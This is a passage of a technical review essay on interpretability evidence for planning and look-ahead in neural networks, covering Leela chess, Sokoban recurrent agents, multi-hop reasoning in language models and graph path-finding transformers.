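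Jenner and colleagues rightly conclude that the probe isn't "doing all the work". But the 77-point gap reflects everything Leela learned about attacks, defences and common tactics, as well as anything specific to the coming moves. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a probe on the raw board or on the weaker trained network.

The same probe would probably do badly on the raw board, simply because it compares only two squares at a time and would have no information about the rest of the position. A fairer baseline would be a separate small network, given the whole board and the first move and trained on the same puzzles to predict the third move. It might do quite well, because the opponent's reply is nearly forced, so the task amounts to finding the best move after a known sacrifice and a predictable capture.

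Little Demon 2's performance is harder to predict because descriptions of the filter differ. According to the paper, the small network gave the first and third moves less than 10% probability each, so its own preferences would be a poor guide to the third move. But *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), which reused the dataset, lists a limit of 5% on the first move and none on the third. If the second description is right, the small network might easily find many of the third moves once the first two had been played. A probe on its hidden states could then score well above 15%, and only Leela's lead over that score would be evidence of more than ordinary chess knowledge.

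### Which puzzles the result covers

Jenner and colleagues test for one particular continuation, so they kept only puzzles that Leela solves. When Leela plays a wrong move, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. The choice is sensible, but the 92% therefore applies to positions where Leela strongly prefers the right moves. It is weak evidence of how often Leela represents its next move in ordinary play, and the researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

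The filter also raised the share of sacrifices. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, because the opponent often captures the piece that has just moved. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, though most were in the same direction. The exception was head L12H12, where zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than zeroing the one between the third and first targets, so the account of that head applies mainly to sacrifices.

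Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves landed on one square and the third on another, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When all three targets differed, patching single heads had little effect. Later in a line, the fifth move's target also had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves shared a square and the fifth landed on another, as when the player sacrifices a second piece.

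These results can support either explanation. A mechanism that works for sacrifices at different points in a line is more general than a memorised tactic. But a general method of looking ahead shouldn't depend so much on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Cruz acknowledges being unable to tell "true planning" from "sophisticated pattern matching".

### Seven moves ahead, and two lines at once

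Cruz also reports that Leela considers up to the seventh move. The evidence for the fifth move is reasonable, since patching its target had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. For the seventh, the effect was small, and the probe did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. The small network was also a weaker check here because, to find enough long puzzles, Cruz let it give the winning first move a probability of up to 20% and set no condition on the opponent's reply.

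Another experiment comes closer to testing for search. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and each move had a clear continuation. Only about 600 of about four million puzzles qualified, and each published comparison uses between 36 and 111 of them. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, which Cruz takes as evidence that Leela considers alternatives.

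Part of this effect follows from how the network turns scores into probabilities. If moves $A$ and $B$ have scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, and no other move has much probability, then

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \approx z_A - z_B$$

so anything that lowers the score of $B$ raises the log odds of $A$ by the same amount. The experiment suggests that Leela represents a later move in each line and that each later move supports its own first move. That goes beyond look-ahead along a single line. It doesn't show that Leela predicts how the two lines will turn out and compares the results. To test for that, a researcher could change the board so that line $B$ has the same moves but a worse outcome, and check whether its score falls accordingly.

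### Whether Leela's play looks like calculation

The essay by p.b. tests for planning by looking at Leela's moves on chess problems that people composed to be hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems, p.b. kept 1,895 with ordinary rules and exactly one winning move. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. If it did so by calculating all the way to mate, longer mates should be harder, but overall it found the first move more often in long mates than in short ones.

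Besides choosing moves, Leela estimates its chance of winning. If it has found a forced mate, that estimate should be close to 100%. The estimate averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% for those it missed. The essay concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success, although the network may combine some look-ahead with a lot of pattern recognition.

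Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right without knowing why it works. The essay has nothing like the small network to filter out such lucky guesses. Jenner and colleagues found that, on their own easier puzzles, the interventions that lowered the odds of the winning move also lowered the estimated chance of winning. So the estimate does depend on the third move's square, at least in those positions. This is to be expected, because the two outputs share nearly all of the network.

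The composed problems show that finding the right move is not enough evidence of look-ahead. A wrong move does not rule out look-ahead either, because a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move.

### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move Leela would choose at each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. In one, a winning rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% at layer 10 but 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move had a higher probability.

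Sandmann and colleagues used filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, including the same small network, and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. Most of the winning moves were also checks or captures, which earlier layers tend to favour, so a middle layer might rank a sacrifice first for a shallow reason. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead.

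A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Patching the third move's target also had a larger effect than patching other squares. By the researchers' threshold, which they based on patches to random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. In the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, they zeroed the weight between the third and first moves' targets, first in head L12H12 alone and then in both L12H12 and L13H3.

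| Attention weights set to zero | Puzzles in which the winning move lost first place |
|---|---|
| The link from third to first target in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The link from third to first target in both heads | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each head | 7.5% |

The controls matter because the winning move was often only narrowly ahead, so even an irrelevant change could displace it. The difference between 44.4% and 7.5% is good evidence that the middle layers often rely on this link to put the winning move first. The true share may be higher, since the information can also travel by other routes.

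The mechanism can therefore be present, and can raise the probability of the winning move, without deciding what Leela plays. A fall in log odds shows that a representation contributes to a move, but not that it determines the choice, so researchers should also report how often an intervention changes the top move. The forgotten puzzles also complicate the argument from behaviour, because Leela's success rate depends on its last layers as well as on any look-ahead. Leela's estimated chance of winning can be just as misleading. In four of the published examples, the estimate was between 2% and 12% before the winning move and at least 98% after it.

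Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers override the sacrifice because safe moves are usually better in ordinary games. They found that late layers favoured safe moves, such as those that protect the king or reduce the opponent's threats, more than earlier layers did. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. They chose the steering strengths on one half of that set and tested them on the other. Random directions tuned in the same way had much less effect.

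The override is well supported, but the steering result has another possible explanation. Since most of the solutions are sacrifices, making Leela more aggressive should help it solve more of the puzzles, even without look-ahead. In the set of 10,000, Leela with steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that steering often recovers a solution Leela had already found. A stricter test would add positions where a similar sacrifice fails. Leela should still reject most of those sacrifices if steering only removes the override, but should play many of them if steering makes it more aggressive.

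## Sokoban: how the evidence stands up

The Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and can push one box at a time but never pull, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block access to everything behind it. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four target squares, and a careless push in the first few moves can make a level impossible to finish.

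*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced the most studied agent, a recurrent network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its hidden state has the same layout as the board. In the usual version, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the neighbouring squares and a rough summary of the whole board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It has no built-in search and no explicit world model. If it plans, the plan could appear in the hidden state as routes across the board, which are much easier to check than a plan for a line of verse.

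### Planning inferred from behaviour

*An investigation of model-free planning* takes a "behaviourist approach", judging the agent by how it plays and not by its inner workings. An agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from few examples and play better with more time to compute, and the DRC did all three. The researchers gave it more time by overriding its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the board stayed the same while the network kept computing. These extra steps improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped hidden state, didn't improve with them.

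*Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about a replication of the agent, calls this gain "highly suggestive of planning", but heuristics could also produce it. The network starts each level with an empty memory, and much of its information spreads from square to square. Any rule that depends on distant parts of the board, such as "keep the corridor open while a box is still inside", may therefore work better after a few extra ticks.

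High success rates are weaker evidence still. A ResNet, a large convolutional network with no memory, solved 96% of the ordinary test levels, and the DRC solved 99%. When the researchers wiped the memory of a DRC with one layer and one tick before every move, it still solved about 95% of easy levels. They used this memoryless agent to build the medium set, keeping a new level only if the agent failed it ten times. The gain from thinking time therefore comes from levels that are too hard for simple reactions, but more complex heuristics might still solve them.

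Bush and colleagues designed a sharper behavioural test. The agent starts beside a box, with a target just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. If the agent were just recognising a blocked entrance, the length of the corridor should make little difference. The result suggests that information has to travel along the corridor before it can change the first push.

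### Reading routes from the hidden state

Bush and colleagues looked for that information by training probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". Their smallest probe used the hidden state at a single square and had only 160 weights, so it could hardly work out a route by itself. The baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. The table shows F1 scores for the third layer, averaged over the five answers.

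| What the probe receives | Agent's route | Boxes' routes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hidden state, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because its probe receives only the contents of one square, while the hidden state at that square can contain information from the whole board. Even a linear probe on the full board would be poor at tracing a route around walls. The gap between the baseline and the hidden-state probe shows that the agent has computed something about routes that is hard to read directly from the board, but not that the agent uses it.

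The method can also give a negative result. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained probes on a layer's entire hidden state to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but beat the raw-board baseline only slightly. The agent seems to store where it and the boxes will go more than the exact timing of those moves.

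### What happens during thinking time

Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the routes decoded by the probes predicted what the agent later did more and more accurately. Planning would produce this trend, but so could a network whose activity simply takes time to settle.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied their own DRC, which has no option to stand still. They found that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. On hard levels, the F1 score for box routes was 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at the same time step in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points outside them. Matching the time step is sensible because the routes tend to improve as a level goes on. However, a poor plan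 has more room to improve, so it would be better to match the starting score too.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. When the agent was about to walk in a circle, they held it still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves it had originally made after circling, for 30 steps or more. The circles therefore seem to matter mostly for the computing time they provide.

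Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million steps over the first 50 million of training. The copies with more readable routes tended to solve more additional levels when given time to think. But many abilities improve early in training, so other measurements might have shown the same correlation. A probe for something unrelated to future moves, such as how many boxes are already on targets, would be a useful control.

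### Steering the agent onto another route

For their main causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route, or pushes a box along it. They tried to make it use the long route by adding the probe's directions for particular answers to the hidden state at chosen squares. They added the direction for "never" along the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the appropriate answer until the agent or box had set off along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used directions from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows success rates on 200 levels of each type.

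| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This test is demanding because the random directions control for the size of the intervention, and an agent that plays incoherently is unlikely to solve the level by the intended route. The test also inserts a plan and checks whether the agent carries it out, whereas most of the chess experiments only disrupted information already there.

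The random probes differed greatly, however. For the agent's route in the third layer, the standard deviation across five random probes was 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have redirected the agent quite often. The third-layer result for boxes is more convincing because random directions rarely worked there. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the levels provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

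Adding "never" along the short route might also make the agent treat that route as blocked, which would change how it perceives the board more than what it plans. When Bush and colleagues left out this step, the success rate fell for both types of level, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The result for boxes therefore depends less on this step.

They also intervened in 200 other corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without thinking time. At the mouth of the corridor, they added the direction for stepping inside, a move the agent would make only after dealing with the first box. In the second layer, this was highly successful at getting the agent to solve the level, which it can do only by pushing the first box out of the way. Adding the direction for that push in the same layer worked no better than adding a random direction. Changing the representation of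 a later step had changed an earlier step, which is good evidence of backward planning.

### Readable information with little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using standard difficult levels and 24,000 data points. For a probe with direction $p$, they changed the hidden state $h$ just enough to bring the probe's score up to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

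When the probe had several possible answers, they also set the scores for the other answers to zero. The average effect is how often the agent then acted as the edit specified. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping a box.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
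| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Editing the box directions changed behaviour about seven times as often as editing the agent's directions. Probes could read both, one somewhat less easily than the other, so the probes alone would suggest that the agent stores both as parts of a plan. The next box was slightly easier to read than the agent's direction, but editing it had even less effect. The agent therefore apparently makes little use of some information that probes can read. One likely reason is that the boxes' routes largely determine the agent's. To push a box left, the agent has to stand on its right, so a record of the agent's route could be mostly a by-product of the plan for the boxes.

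The three weaker probes also serve as a rough control for the strong one. Edits made with them were broadly similar in strength but had little effect, so the strong probe's 49.3% is unlikely to come from simply disturbing the network. Edits along random directions would test this more directly.

The figures are lower than those of Bush and colleagues partly because the levels differ. The handmade levels always offered another workable route, while in a hard level many alternative pushes would make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent tended to ignore edits that would trap a box. The best-case score, which allows for this, is 82.5%, close to the 80.6% for boxes in the handmade levels.

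Bush and colleagues also edited several squares at every step and scored the whole route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and scored a single move. The neighbouring squares therefore still held the old plan, which could have led the agent back to it. This difference may explain much of the larger gap for the agent's own route, since steering that route in the handmade levels depended heavily on adding "never" to the alternative. How each paper changed the hidden state is less likely to explain the lower figures, because Taufeeque and colleagues report that they saw effects on hard levels only with their more precise method.

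*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the probe is partly responsible for the weak effect. Taufeeque and colleagues edited individual numbers in the hidden state instead of the directions that probes had found. Editing the numbers for the agent's movement changed its action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% at best for the probe. For boxes, the success rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. They explain that training a probe gives weight to any number that helps predict the route, including those that only accompany the plan. They add that the agent-movement numbers matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included moments when it was. The 7.1% therefore measures the effect of one probe's directions, and the agent may use the underlying information considerably more than that.

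### How a route forms

The same study worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The 32 numbers at each square, across three layers, form 96 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels, which represent movement along a route. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The agent builds a route roughly as follows:

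1. Weights that read the board activate a few squares around the boxes and the agent, and a few leading to the targets.
2. Other weights extend these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker connections add turns, so routes tend to continue straight where they can.
3. Obstacles contribute negative values, which stop the extension. The same weights can carry a negative value back along a route and remove it, so that an alternative can form.
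4. Where directions conflict at a square, the channels for imminent moves suppress one another until the strongest remains.

This would explain why longer corridors require more thinking time, since a route grows by only a few squares per tick.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger loss from erasing all the path channels wasn't just due to erasing more channels.

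They also predicted that, if the extension weights build the routes, strengthening them should help the agent maintain longer ones. With those weights multiplied by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the extension weights and the competition between directions in four other trained networks, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run.

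### Does the agent search?

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence in 2024 that the agent doesn't search, partly because they could not find a separate value for each plan or any sign that several plans were present at once. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The 2025 study, however, found that when a level had two equally good routes for a box, both appeared in the path channels within the first tick and grew from both ends until one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the competing directions, both routes stayed active. The agent can therefore hold two candidate routes and settle on one, which meets two parts of the 2024 definition of search.

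The remaining part is evaluating how each candidate would turn out. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path channel to an estimate of how good a move is, and they call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But they also report that a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, although every extra step reduces the reward. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The agent's choice seems to depend mainly on which route connects first, with obstacles eliminating some routes.

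Some examples from Bush and colleagues suggest more than a race. In several, the agent at first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one, apparently because the other had nowhere else to go. In others, the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level, and the agent formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the agent sometimes kept to the old one. These examples were selected, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

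The agent meets the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use, since it drops routes that it cannot complete. By the stricter definition from 2024, the evidence for search is incomplete. A good test would use levels where the first route to connect makes another box impossible to place, but a slower route doesn't. The researcher would count how often the agent switches to the slower route before its first irreversible push, and compare this with matched levels where the faster route is harmless. An agent that only takes whichever route connects first should switch about equally rarely in both.

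### An agent that does not plan

The Sokoban studies lack a competent agent that is known not to plan. A ResNet may not qualify, even though it has no memory and can't benefit from thinking steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on their ResNet, it reached an F1 score of 84.5 on medium levels, close to the DRC's 86.4 on hard ones. Bush and colleagues could also steer their own ResNet onto longer routes, most successfully at its first layer. Either these networks build a plan within a single pass, or both probing and steering can succeed on a network that plays by heuristics.

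The memoryless DRC that helped to create the medium levels would make a better baseline. It solves most easy levels, but with one layer and one tick it has little opportunity to extend a route square by square. A researcher could train the usual probes on it, using levels that both agents solve, and compare how far ahead the probes predict box movements in each agent. The steering test could then be repeated with the same handmade levels and random directions. If both tests worked equally well on the memoryless agent, they would no longer be evidence that routes are built step by step, and the case would depend on the corridor results and the analysis of the weights.

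## Multi-step reasoning and code: how the evidence stands up

The routes in a Sokoban agent's hidden state describe moves it will make later, whereas a language model answering a question often computes a partial result that leads to the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may first work out "Texas". This partial result is not a plan, because the answer is the next word and there are no steps in between for a goal to shape. In planning, a later output, such as the end of a path or the last line of a function, helps determine what the model outputs now.

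The two are easy to confuse because working back from a goal also produces intermediate results. A researcher can separate them by keeping the facts the same and changing the goal. If a prompt lists the same roads but names another destination, a model that plans should often take a different first turn. Questions like the one about Dallas can't provide this test, but they can help show whether a model combines two facts internally. A model that can't do that is unlikely to work out a longer route before it starts writing.

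### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". In Haiku itself, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital led it to write words that weren't capitals.

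In the most informative test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated California features, which they had found in the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Disrupting the model in a general way would be unlikely to produce California's capital, so the representation of the state does affect the answer.

However, Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut. Many texts mention both Dallas and Austin, so a model can learn to connect them without going through Texas. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. It also can't show how common two-step reasoning is, since the researchers chose their examples from the roughly one in four prompts where their method gave a satisfying account.

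### Two-step questions without the shortcut

To find out how often models combine facts, researchers need questions that models can't answer by direct association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, using four filters to remove cases where a shortcut could work. One of their examples of a shortcut involves the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to identify the year, 1984, and then the host. But it could answer "United States" because it associates the actress with that country, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

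| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Choice of facts | Questions where a name gives the answer away, or where a simpler fact links the subject to the answer |
| Shared documents | Questions whose subject and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public training collections |
| Guessing | Correct answers that the model also gives when the question says only "the person" or leaves the subject out |
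| Written reasoning | Responses that state the intermediate fact or list several possible answers |

The filtered test has 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues scored each model only on questions where it could supply both facts separately:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{combined questions answered correctly}}{\text{questions where both separate facts are correct}}$$

Among the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so the difficult part was combining the facts without writing out the steps. Scores also depended heavily on the type of intermediate fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 82.6% and 84.5% when it was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year.

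The low overall scores mostly reflect questions whose intermediate step is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. Only 166 questions go through a country, and 123 of those ask for a national anthem. The test therefore shows that models can combine some facts without an obvious shortcut, but a single average is a poor measure of how well they do it in general.

Without the filters, the average score on a similar set of questions was about three times as high. In an older test of the same ability, 85% of the questions had a subject and answer that appeared together somewhere in one public collection of text.

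Yang and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so some shortcuts may remain. They could inspect it for OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public. In 13 of 110 suitable cases, OLMo answered the combined question correctly at some point in training, although the subject and answer had never appeared together in its training text. In 12 of the 13, it had learned the separate facts first, as one would expect if it was combining them.

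These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but scale alone doesn't guarantee it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

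Another way to test for shortcuts is to plant one in the training data and then remove it at test time. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) did this with COCONUT, a method that trains a model to reason in hidden states instead of words. Models trained on ordinary multi-step questions scored slightly above 60%, whether or not the test contained the planted clues. Models trained with the clues scored nearly 100% when the clues pointed to the right answer, 13% when there were none and almost zero when they pointed to a wrong answer. Without the other two tests, the score of nearly 100% would have looked like excellent reasoning.

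### A network that works back from its goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a task in which the goal does determine the next step. They trained a small transformer with six layers and 1.2 million weights to find paths through 16-node trees. The prompt lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. At a fork, it must choose the branch that contains the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

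The network solves the problem backward:

1. In the first layer, it stores each edge's starting node at the position of the node the edge leads to. It also copies the goal to the position where it is about to write.
2. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the node it has reached and fetches the node above it.
3. After up to five such steps, the network has found which branch leads to the goal, and writes the next node on it.

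The main test of this account replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head carries information only about that node, the replacement should not affect performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly 100% of its performance.

That percentage needs to be close to 100 to mean much, because zero corresponds to spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. At a fork, a network that narrowed the 16 nodes' 32 tokens down to the two possible branches and then guessed would score about 80%. The score of nearly 100% shows that the heads' outputs also preserve the choice between branches.

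For longer paths, the network runs the same process from several nodes at once and stores the partial paths at positions that hold no other useful information, such as commas. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced these stored paths with ones from other trees, the change had no effect for goals up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The network also has a fallback that favours branches that don't end at the next node, whatever the goal is. The researchers analysed only prompts that listed edges from the bottom of the tree to the top, so the details may differ for other orders.

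This is backward planning, because the goal determines the steps that lead to it. The network doesn't choose the goal, which is in the prompt. It also doesn't search by evaluating several futures, since each node has only one node above it. Its six layers limit how many steps it can trace back in one pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes how even a single layer can solve this kind of problem if the model first writes the path from the goal to the root.

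### Other ways to solve a graph

Graph problems have shortcuts too. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested for them with pairs of graphs that differed in one local detail, such as how many edges led into each possible answer. That detail strongly affected models trained to answer directly, so their accuracy depended partly on counting edges. It had much less effect on models trained to reason in hidden states, which also represented variables from a search procedure. Models that wrote out their reasoning had another bias, tending to step first to the node with fewer incoming edges relative to outgoing ones. Matched pairs make a good baseline because the correct answer stays the same while the shortcut changes.

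Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for evidence that a model represents more than one possible path. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. They compressed the model's hidden states for the prompt into short codes, then measured how much information the codes shared with the decoy and with the correct path the model didn't take. For short paths, the codes shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. For longer paths, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45.

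The decoy is a much better baseline than chance because it comes from the same prompt. But unlike a correct path, it doesn't reach the goal. A model that only marked the nodes next to the goal would probably also carry more information about the unused path than about the decoy, without having worked out any route. A stricter decoy would pass next to the goal but not connect to the start.

### When training never teaches the first choice

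A model can get nearly every node of a path right without being able to plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node. The model has to write the arm that ends at a given goal. Only the first step from the centre requires a choice, because every later node has just one edge leading outward.

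In ordinary training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. Once it has seen the correct first node, it can find each later node by looking up a single edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Because this lookup is enough to predict nearly all the tokens, the model can learn to trace the path back from the goal only from predicting the first node. Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, both failed to learn to trace the path.

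In a star with five arms and paths of five nodes, including the centre, a model that guesses the arm and looks up the rest gets the first node of the arm right a fifth of the time and the other four tokens every time. Its average accuracy per token is 84% when it sees the correct preceding tokens, but it writes only 20% of paths correctly. A probe partway along an arm could also predict the remaining nodes very well, as with the model that prints even numbers. This failed model is a useful baseline for path-finding experiments because it follows paths competently but doesn't choose them by their destination. At the first node of an arm, any test for planning should give a different result for this model than for one that does choose by destination.

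Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that next-token training might fail in the same way on harder tasks, such as writing stories. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that this conclusion is too broad. Frydenlund's transformers failed the original form of the task even on nine-node graphs, but several small changes made it learnable. These included hiding some of the correct preceding tokens during training, and listing each arm's edges from the centre outward, interleaved with the edges of other arms. Most of the changes kept ordinary next-token training, but all worked less well on larger graphs.

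Frydenlund's explanation is that the original task can't be broken into easier parts. When the earlier nodes are hidden, the model has to trace part of the path back from the goal to predict a node in the middle of the path, which is a shorter version of the problem it faces at the centre. This may also explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to plan with ordinary training. A tree has forks at different distances from the goal, so the network can learn the backward step from the nearer forks and then use it for the farther ones.

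### Which quantities a solution will need

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with GPT-2's design on artificial school maths problems that could include information the answer didn't require. A problem might relate the numbers of backpacks in various classrooms and ask for one total. The training solutions computed only the quantities needed for the answer, and the models learned to solve problems with almost no unneeded calculations.

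This behaviour is evidence that the goal guides the steps, because a model that computed whatever it could from the available numbers would write many irrelevant lines. The researchers also replaced the questions with ones about other quantities in the same problems, which changed what the solutions needed. Correct solutions to these questions contained about 0.5 unneeded quantities on average, even for problems much longer than those in training. However, the model could be deciding one line at a time whether a quantity is needed, without having the full list of needed quantities at the start.

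Ye and colleagues used probes to argue that the model does have a list of the quantities it will need before it writes any of its solution. They tested whether a nearly linear probe, applied at the end of the problem, could predict if a given quantity would be needed. The probe was right at least 94% of the time on ordinary problems and about 90% to 96% of the time on problems with new questions. It did much better than the same method on a randomly initialised network, and much better than always guessing the more common answer.

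Neither control rules out the possibility that the trained network recognized a quantity as needed only after the probe's prompt named it. They added the quantity's description to the end of the problem and probed the hidden state after it, so the network processed the description with all its layers and could attend to the whole problem while doing so. A random network can't do this calculation, so its failure doesn't exclude that possibility.

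A better baseline would be a model trained on the same problems, but with solutions that compute every quantity, needed or not. This model would have to work out how the quantities depend on one another but would not need to select among them. If the same probe succeeded on it, the probe would be detecting an ability to analyse the problem rather than a plan for the solution.

The model's mistakes provide some further support for Ye and colleagues. When the model computed a quantity it didn't need, the probe had usually classified that quantity as needed. On problems with new questions at the end, the probe correctly classified only 17% to 49% of these quantities. The probe's result is evidently related to what the model writes, although a confusing problem could mislead the model separately before it starts writing and while it writes. A more direct test would be to change the hidden state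 before the first line and check whether the model then adds the corresponding calculation.

Before the question appeared in the problem, the probe could also decode which quantities depended on which. At that point there is no goal to plan for. Working out the dependencies in advance is useful when the question could be about any quantity, so this result fits pre-caching better than planning.

### How far ahead a written chain of thought is planned

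Models that write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, can write down an intermediate result and use it later. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the coming text such models determine in advance. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks. At each position, they trained probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

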